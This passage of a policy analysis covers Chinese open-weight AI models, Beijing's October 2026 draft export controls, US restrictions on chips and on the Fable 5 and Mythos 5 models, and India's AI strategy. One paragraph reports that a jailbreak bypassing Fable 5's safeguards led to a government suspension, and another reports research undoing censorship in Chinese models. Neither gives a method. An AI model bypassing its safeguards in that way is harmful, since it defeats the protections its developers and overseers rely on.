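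The claim of overcapacity is weak. In July 2026, weeks before the paper appeared, Moonshot stopped taking subscriptions for Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its compute. The paper cites K3 as a case of distillation but does not address the halt. It attributes DeepSeek's freeze on new registrations in January 2025 to poor planning for a sudden rush of users. That may be true of DeepSeek, but a company that could easily rent spare capacity would not have to turn away paying customers. The paper also mentions that Chinese cloud providers have been under pressure to raise their prices, which is hard to reconcile with overcapacity.

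There can be a chip shortage even while some chips sit idle, if the idle ones are unsuitable for running large models. Kimi K3 has more than two trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of fifteen H200 chips, or 32 of Huawei's Ascend 910B. Chips spread across small data centres, or joined by slow connections, are little use for running a model that large.

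However, the halt does not prove Kumar right about motives. Moonshot had published K2's weights a year earlier, and Yang explained it at the time as a way to find customers. Open weights also only partly help a company short of chips. Other hosts can serve the users Moonshot turns away, but most of the money from those users goes to the hosts.

Kumar's explanation is plausible for start-ups without data centres, but Alibaba remains the best evidence against it. Baidu, however, also has its own cloud and keeps its ERNIE 5.0 model closed, so a large stock of chips does not reliably lead to openness. The authors allow that inference constraints are "at most, a secondary factor", which is probably right for the industry as a whole and too dismissive for companies like Moonshot. The Economist's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* (2026) predicts a severe but temporary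 effect, which may soon provide a better test. If Kumar is right, the start-ups hit hardest should become keener to publish their models.

### When the authors expect Beijing to restrict models

Kotasthane and colleagues think three conditions have to be met, roughly in sequence, before restriction makes sense for Beijing.

The market must shrink to between five and eight large companies, because Beijing cannot coordinate seven hundred. This consolidation is already under way, and the authors argue that American controls may be speeding it up. A laboratory that cannot buy Nvidia chips has to use Huawei's, which the authors put at about 60 percent of the H100's performance in inference. Each training run then costs more, and companies with little money fail sooner. Controls meant to slow Chinese AI could therefore make it easier for the Chinese state to control. The argument is plausible,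 but nobody has separated this effect from that of the price war that was already driving weak companies out. Published weights also work against consolidation, because they let a laboratory with little money start from a richer competitor's model.

Foreign developers must also depend on Chinese cloud services so heavily that they would pay rather than leave. The authors estimate that this will take another 12 to 18 months. Developers have built more than 200,000 models on Qwen, but many of them could easily switch to another model, and the authors accept that such counts do not prove lock-in.

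The last condition is that China has little left to gain from further free releases, because Meta, Mistral and others are holding down the price of AI without Chinese help. The authors consider this condition the hardest to put a date on. Taking the three together, they expect "graduated restriction" to begin in late 2028. Companies might wait six months after offering a model as a paid service before publishing its weights, or need a licence to release their most capable models. They might also leave certain abilities out of the published version. Members of WAICO could get better terms than non-members.

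The last condition has a problem. The authors say restriction gives Beijing leverage only if other countries' laboratories need a long time, perhaps 12 to 18 months, to replace the missing Chinese models. But once those laboratories can hold prices down by themselves, they can also replace the Chinese models quickly. Beijing would therefore be waiting until it had little to lose from restriction, and by then restriction would achieve very little. A government that wanted bargaining power would act earlier, while the best open models were still Chinese.

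Beijing may also have a political reason that does not depend on any of these conditions. In *Where Censorship Lives on Chinese Open Weight AI Models*, Reddy (2026) put three sensitive questions to GLM 5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, through its maker's own chat service and through hosts outside China. The Chinese service gave a blank response when asked whether 4 June 1989 was a massacre, rejected a question about whether Taiwan is a country, and answered a request for criticism of China's leaders with official messaging. The foreign hosts returned detailed answers to all three and called the Tiananmen killings a massacre. Reddy infers that the censorship is in the software around the model, not in its weights.

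He ran each question only once and calls the results indicative. They may not hold for other models. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, the company CTGT found that DeepSeek's V4 Flash refused political questions or "whitewashed" its answers. If CTGT ran the model outside China, some of DeepSeek's censorship is probably in the weights.

Reddy thinks Beijing is unlikely to force censorship into the weights, because that would make Chinese models less competitive abroad. But his co-author Kotasthane (2026), in *China Touts AI Clout, But Its Openness Won't Last*, says models that speak freely once they leave China threaten the Communist Party's control of the narrative. In that piece, published two weeks before the joint paper, he predicted that China would impose export controls on its frontier open-weight models before 1 January 2028,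 such as licences or limits on parameter count. The joint paper gives the later date, which he repeated in his newsletter, in *#356 When Will China Block Its Open-weight Models?*. Kotasthane alone made the earlier forecast.

### China's draft controls of October 2026

Beijing began restricting other parts of its AI industry before it turned to models. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, was founded in Beijing and moved to Singapore in 2025. That December it agreed to sell itself to Meta for about $2 billion. Chinese regulators barred two of the founders from leaving the country, and in April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission ordered Meta to undo the purchase. In *China, Meta, Manus, and the new shape of high-tech geopolitics* (2026), a Takshashila Institution post, Reddy concluded that governments now use investment, trade and competition law interchangeably as weapons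 in technology disputes, and that Beijing had come to treat agents, as well as chips and models, as strategic assets.

Reddy was right about agents. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those whose export China bans or restricts. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) counts 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Of the 40, the ministries would ban the export of 14 outright and require a licence for the other 26. The journalist Rong Zhihui (荣智慧, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets out the main AI entries:

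- **Banned:** models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", high-performance agents built for defence, critical infrastructure or sensitive government work, and AI that generates malicious code.
- **Models needing a licence:** those that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, have at least two trillion parameters, or rank among the world's ten most capable. Meeting any one of these is enough.
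- **Agents needing a licence:** among others, systems that can reliably break a task into 20 or more steps, coordinate 60 agents at once, or choose correctly among 200 outside tools.
- **Other technologies needing a licence:** certain chip and computing-cluster technologies, and AI that helps to find software vulnerabilities.

The training threshold is high, at about thirty times the compute used to train DeepSeek's V3. Washington used the same figure for closed models in the diffusion rule. The ranking test is less predictable, because a company cannot know months ahead which models will be in the top ten on the day it releases its own.

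The ministries still allow ordinary use of Chinese AI, so foreigners may use even a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface. A company needs permission to sell the technology, license it for use abroad, transfer control of it to a foreign owner or install an unpublished restricted model on foreign premises. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) describes this as a distinction between transferring technology and providing access. Nobody can take back a model that has been downloaded, but customers who only have access depend on a Chinese company to keep the service running.

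The draft exempts technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Rong reads this as exempting the published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, although both exceed two trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion and would fall under the draft because of its ranking, but its weights are also public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is not exempt because it is closed.

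The exemption does not settle whether a company can release its next model, because the weights are not yet public when the company decides to publish them. AsiaOne reported in October 2026, in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. These terms are more lenient than those for closed models, but a ministry can still delay or refuse a licence.

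One rule, already in force since 16 October, requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics says this applies even to exports already under way, but that control does not usually mean a ban (China Money Network, *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology*, 2026). DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered within a week (Shangyou News 上游新闻, *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, 2026). The public could comment on the draft until 15 November.

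### How far the draft counts against the forecast

Beijing published the draft ten weeks after the Takshashila Institution paper, about two years before the authors expected restrictions to begin. They had some warning, since their paper cites a July Financial Times report that regulators had asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should keep freely downloading Chinese models. Reddy and Kotasthane returned to the subject in "China's open AI advantage may not last forever", published in The Hindu on 16 September.

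The paper predicted the form of the restrictions well. The draft sets thresholds based on size and capability, and it favours access through a service over handing the technology across. Whether the paper was right about timing depends on what counts as a restriction. If it means that foreigners can no longer download a new frontier model, or have to wait for it, the draft has not brought that about, and the forecast of late 2028 could still prove right. If it means a legal duty to ask or inform the state before exporting frontier technology, restriction began in October 2026. Kotasthane's solo forecast did better because it listed licences and parameter thresholds, but it will be fulfilled only if the final rules cover open-weight releases.

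The draft is harder to reconcile with the three conditions. Beijing did not wait for foreign developers to become locked in or for the gains from free models to run out. It also did not need the market to shrink first, because a threshold of two trillion parameters covers only a handful of companies, however many small ones survive. The authors modelled when restriction would benefit China, but gave too little thought to when a cautious state would want the power to restrict. Those dates can be years apart, because the power is easy to acquire and Beijing can leave it unused.

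Reddy responded quickly to the draft. The Takshashila Institution published his post "China's AI Export Order: What It Does and What It Means for India" on 18 October, and The Indian Express ran his article "China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall" two days later. A switch describes the draft better than the paper's picture of conditions met in sequence. Beijing would learn from registration who is exporting what, and could use licensing to stop a particular release without banning open models in general. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) similarly argues that Beijing is not closing the outflow now but is making clear that it can. The first sign that Beijing had used this power would probably be a Chinese laboratory selling access to a new model but delaying publication of the weights without much explanation.

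## What the rivalry means for India's access and strategy

India depends on both rivals. Its companies run AI on American chips, pay for American models and increasingly use Chinese ones to save money. Reddy is still fairly relaxed about India's access to chips, and he thinks the country should focus on using AI well, since it cannot make every part of the technology itself. He and his co-authors set out the view on access in May 2025, and events since then have tested it more for models than for chips.

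### India's limits under the diffusion rule

For India and the rest of the middle tier, BIS set limits in total processing performance, so a stronger chip used up more of the allowance. Sahu and Rao (2025), in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000*, converted them into numbers of Nvidia's H100. Both work at Takshashila, but Reddy did not sign their analysis. They found three main routes:

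- **Ordinary licences.** Exporters could ship India the equivalent of 50,000 H100s in total up to 2027, or 100,000 if New Delhi reached an agreement with Washington. BIS would serve applicants in order of arrival, and the limit did not renew each year.
- **Small orders.** An Indian company could import up to 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, for work such as scientific research or drug discovery.
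- **Authorised operators.** A company that became a "National Validated End User" could deploy up to 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, 270,000 by 2026 and 320,000 by 2027. Each authorised company had its own allowance, separate from the national limit.

An older authorisation from 2007 also existed, but its relevance to India was unclear.

India could therefore have obtained far more than 50,000 chips. By 2027 a single authorised company could have run a cluster three times the size of xAI's Colossus, the largest publicly known cluster in January 2025. To be authorised, though, an operator had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security standard for cloud services, and keep its supply chain independent of China. Sahu and Rao also thought it implausible that Washington would authorise any operator without assurances from the Indian government, so India would have had to negotiate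 politically for the largest allowance.

### The limits against India's own purchases

The IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government's main AI programme, pays for computing power, datasets and Indian models. In January 2025 it planned to deploy between 10,000 and 18,000 GPUs. By the end of that year the government was reporting 38,000 (KPMG, *Artificial intelligence for Bharat innovation and inclusion at scale*, 2026). The table compares these numbers with the national limit of 50,000. Its last column assumes every chip is an Nvidia B200, which has about 2.2 times the processing performance of an H100.

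| GPUs in the IndiaAI Mission | Share of the limit if all are H100s | Share of the limit if all are B200s |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (low end of the plan) | 20% | 44% |
| 18,000 (high end of the plan) | 36% | 79% |
| 38,000 (December 2025) | 76% | 167% |

In their May 2025 paper for the Takshashila Institution, Reddy and his co-authors claimed that the limits were "far higher" than Indian demand and that India could have bought all the chips it wanted for the next few years. They were right about the mission's plan as it stood in January, which fitted under the limit even with the stronger chip.

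The December figure of 38,000 chips leaves less room under the limits. If all of them were H100s that arrived after the start of 2025, one government programme would have used three-quarters of a three-year allowance in a single year. Apart from small orders and authorised operators, every private data centre in India would have had to share the remaining 12,000 until 2027. If the chips were B200s, the mission alone would have needed the higher limit that came with a government agreement. The true share was probably lower, because the government's total counts weaker chips along with strong ones. Still, the claim that the limits would not bind for years seems to hold only if Washington had also granted authorisations generously.

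### Indirect harm, and whether the state should buy GPUs

The May 2025 paper argued that the rule would harm India mainly in indirect ways. Many multinationals run Global Capability Centres in India, offices where local staff do engineering and other skilled work for the whole company. Such an office might have found the national limit used up, or needed authorisation that an office in Britain or Japan did not. Companies would then have preferred to build their most advanced technology in top-tier countries, and Indian talent and investment would have followed. The paper also objected on principle to a rule that let a foreign government set the terms of India's technology policy.

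This is plausible, but nobody could observe it, since BIS withdrew the rule before companies had to comply. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the limits were far above demand, because a limit that nobody expects to reach should not deter investors much. The argument works if companies plan data centres and research offices many years ahead and worry about 2028 or 2030, for which BIS had set no limits.

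After the withdrawal, the authors advised the government to reconsider buying GPUs itself, since Indian companies were free to buy all the chips they needed and the state could turn to other priorities. The government did the opposite, and by December the mission had more than twice the maximum number of GPUs in its January plan.

The advice is sound if the only reason for public purchases is to secure a supply. But subsidised computing also helps universities and start-ups that are free to buy chips but may not be able to afford them. Public purchases also provide some insurance, to which the authors gave little weight. A GPU in an Indian data centre keeps working after Washington changes its export rules, while a model run on an American company's servers can become unavailable the same day.

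### The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it complied by switching both models off for all customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

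Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a transparent process set out in law.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The German broadcaster DW describes them as a small group of American cybersecurity firms. Four days later the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 began to return worldwide on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity,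 and to help with standards for later models, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

Indian users lost the two models for less than three weeks and could fall back on older ones, so the direct damage was probably small. But Indian companies are building these services into their work. Tata Consultancy Services, an IT company, has agreed to provide Anthropic's Claude to 50,000 of its employees and to build products on it for banks and hospitals. The diffusion rule gave exporters four months to prepare, but the June order cut off a service that people were already using, without warning.

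The order does not directly refute the relaxed view of May 2025, which concerned chips, because it left chip sales to India unchanged. Reddy and his co-authors had also mentioned the possibility of something similar. They wrote that many experts expected governments to put the most advanced models under secrecy or strict regulation, which would divide the world between those with highly capable systems and those with weaker open-source ones. However, they treated this as a distant prospect linked to artificial general intelligence, and it did not affect their advice. A year later, a letter from the Commerce Department was enough to impose a similar restriction.

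### What Washington has promised India

India raised the matter in Washington while both models were still off. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, was there for a summit of Pax Silica, an American initiative to build AI supply chains without China. He said US officials had assured India that access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off", as Seth (2026) reported in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*.

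Krishnan called this an understanding and did not point to any signed text. The wording also leaves a large gap, because it protects only access that India already has. Krishnan added that the Americans were considering a review of models before release. Washington could use such a review to keep a new model from foreigners from the outset without breaking the understanding.

In November 2026 India joined the US-led San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains. Jacob Helberg, the American official promoting the pact, said it covers semiconductors, minerals, energy and manufacturing (Outlook India, *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). These areas matter to India because it wants a chip industry, but they do not include guaranteed access to American models.

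India has so far fared well under the chip rules. BIS left it off November's list of five countries that need licences. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation said that the four Southeast Asian countries on that list had served as transshipment networks, according to Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026). If that was why BIS listed them, India's position depends partly on its own traders' conduct. Sahu and Rao warned in 2025 that re-exporting chips through Indian companies to Russia might bring more restrictions. The relaxed view of chips has held up, but if BIS did decide to require licences for India, it might give no more than the three days' notice that Malaysia had.

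### The sovereignty Reddy thinks India can get

Reddy's fullest answer to this dependence is the Takshashila Institution's March 2026 article *Not The AI Sovereignty We Want, But The One We Can Get*. "Sovereignty" was a popular word at the AI summit in Delhi the month before, and he thinks people use it to mean too many things. He defines the goal as a resilient technology ecosystem in which India chooses its tools according to its own national interest. Building every layer at home, from chips to applications, is one way to achieve that, but he thinks India may not be able to do it.

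His main evidence is a comparison of spending. The IndiaAI Mission has about $1.2 billion to spend over five years. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $91 billion on capital investment in 2025 and was forecast to spend almost twice that in 2026. At its 2025 rate, Alphabet spends the equivalent of the mission's five-year budget in five days.

The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because Alphabet's spending also supports its search, video and cloud businesses, and the mission's budget excludes private Indian investment. Reddy, Kotasthane and Pai estimate that training a leading open-weight model costs $200 million, so the mission could in theory pay for six. But India could probably afford only to train one good model, not to keep up with Google, because a final training run is the smaller part of what a laboratory spends on computing for research, and the model would need a successor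 within months.

Reddy therefore expects a few companies to dominate the most advanced models, and he would be content if those companies came from several countries, even if none were Indian. He wants India to rely on open-source models where it can. They usually trail the best closed models, but he thinks they are good enough for most purposes, and users can run them on their own machines and keep control of their data. He would also apply the principle of "public money, public code", under which any Indian developer should be able to build on a model or tool that the state pays for. He thinks funding alone is not enough, because developers ignore good academic models that they cannot easily find or install.

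Reddy has in mind uses in farming, health care and education. These sectors serve huge numbers of people who can pay very little, so American laboratories have little reason to build for them. His example is an app in which a specialised model, trained on local soils, weather and crop diseases, identifies crop pests from a photograph. A small language model then lets the farmer talk to the app in her own language, by voice if she prefers. Neither model needs to be a frontier model or use much computing power.

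Such an app does need data, which Reddy calls the bottleneck because many of the necessary datasets do not exist. A survey of 308 people in India's AI sector by The Dialogue, a policy think tank, partly supports him. Respondents named the shortage of skilled people and the lack of standardised data as the main constraints, according to Rediff's *Report Highlights Key Challenges For India's AI Growth* (2026). Reddy says much less about skills in the March article.

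There is some evidence that adoption can speed up once someone has done the initial work. Digital Watch's *Building Population-Scale Digital Public Infrastructure for AI* (2026) summarises a session in Delhi where Nandan Nilekani, who led the creation of India's digital identity system, said that an AI farming service took nine months to set up in Maharashtra, three months in Ethiopia and three weeks at Amul, the Indian dairy cooperative. Those figures measure how fast an organisation can launch a service, but Reddy's strategy ultimately depends on whether farmers then harvest more.

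### Depending on neither power

If India uses other countries' models, it still has to choose its suppliers. Indian companies have been moving to Chinese models, and one investor told Nikkei Asia that start-ups were cutting their costs by "an order of magnitude". Kotasthane and colleagues, including Reddy, advise India to use several model ecosystems and avoid depending on any single source, American or Chinese. They also recommend *atmashakti*, or self-strength, which means becoming very capable in a few segments rather than trying to be self-sufficient. The segments they choose are applications, data, designing chips for running models on local devices, and fine-tuning models for particular fields.

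They are not very worried about Beijing closing the supply, because they expect laboratories elsewhere to take over. They estimate, though, that this could take more than a year. During that time, an Indian company could keep using the versions it had already downloaded, but it would fall behind competitors with access to newer ones.

### From access in 2024 to adoption in 2026

Reddy's emphasis has changed since his earlier work. *A Pathway to AI Governance* (2023), a discussion document he wrote with Pai, Panicker, Satya Sahu and Sridhar Krishna, examined each stage of the AI supply chain from the standpoint of India's national interest. He drew on it for his own February 2024 article, *Building the Yard*, whose title plays on the American phrase "small yard, high fence".

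In 2024 Reddy worried mostly about market concentration. He called Nvidia's share of the GPU market, more than 90 percent, a geopolitical risk, and three American companies held 65 percent of the cloud market. He wanted regulators to stop these companies from using their power at one stage to shut out rivals at another, so that Indian firms could "compete with global giants". He already doubted that Indian firms could compete in building models. India had 16 percent of the world's AI workforce, but more than 80 percent of its best AI researchers moved abroad. He thought India's engineers would do better at building applications, and he wanted the state to create open datasets that represented India's population.

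By March 2026 Reddy had accepted concentration at the frontier and placed his hopes in what India could do with the results. The survey by The Dialogue suggests this change was sensible, since respondents saw market concentration as a smaller obstacle than skills or data. On 30 September 2026 the Takshashila Institution published "Why and How India Should Accelerate AI Diffusion", by Reddy and Panicker, whose title presents faster adoption as an aim in itself.

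In 2024 Reddy warned that widespread adoption could destroy low-skilled jobs that much of India's labour force depends on. He did not raise this risk again in the March 2026 article, although the faster adoption he now favours would increase it.

### The case for building chips and frontier models at home

Many people in Indian technology think this strategy is not ambitious enough. At the Bengaluru Tech Summit in November 2026, Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam, an Indian company that develops language models, compared India's position with the colonial cotton trade, when the country exported raw cotton and imported finished cloth. He said India now exports data and imports intelligence and risks becoming a "digital colony", according to Business Today's *India's ChatGPT obsession is no measure of AI success* (2026). In a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Debjani Ghosh rejected the choice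 between frontier research and adoption, saying India needs both.

The June order is these critics' best evidence, because it showed that a supplier can withdraw a frontier model without notice. Reddy's preference for open models answers them only in part. An old model is good enough for identifying pests, but it may not be enough for cyber defence. Mythos 5 was built for security work, and Axios reported that its removal stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies. A country that waits for an open-weight equivalent may spend months facing attackers who already have something better. On this view, India needs its own frontier models, and its own chips to run them, for much the same reason that it makes some of its own weapons.

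Reddy's reply on models is mainly about cost. On chips, he and his co-authors agreed in 2025 that India has good reason to develop a baseline capability, but thought it highly unlikely that India could do this quickly on its own, because it relies heavily on foreign software and machinery. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had spoken of an indigenous GPU by 2029. Washington could still block such a chip before it is made, by withholding the design software or the manufacturing tools. Reddy and his co-authors added that the help India gets from the countries that supply these will depend partly on its own position in the AI supply chain, which is a reason to become indispensable in some part of that chain before trying to make everything.

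This is a convincing reply to anyone who wants complete self-sufficiency. It is weaker against the smaller proposal that India should keep enough of its own GPUs in the country to run strong open-weight models for its government, hospitals and banks if foreign services stop. That would cost far less than a frontier laboratory and would fit Reddy's strategy well. It is also a better argument for the government's GPU purchases than he and his co-authors allowed in 2025.

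Sarvam plans to run open-weight models, several of them Chinese, for its customers. Some Indians have objected because the state gave the company preferential access to GPUs. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, call the objection legitimate but put more of the blame on the government for backing selected companies without building an industry around them. Reddy's principles would allow Sarvam to use Chinese models, but his principle of "public money, public code" would require the company to publish whatever it had built with the state's help.
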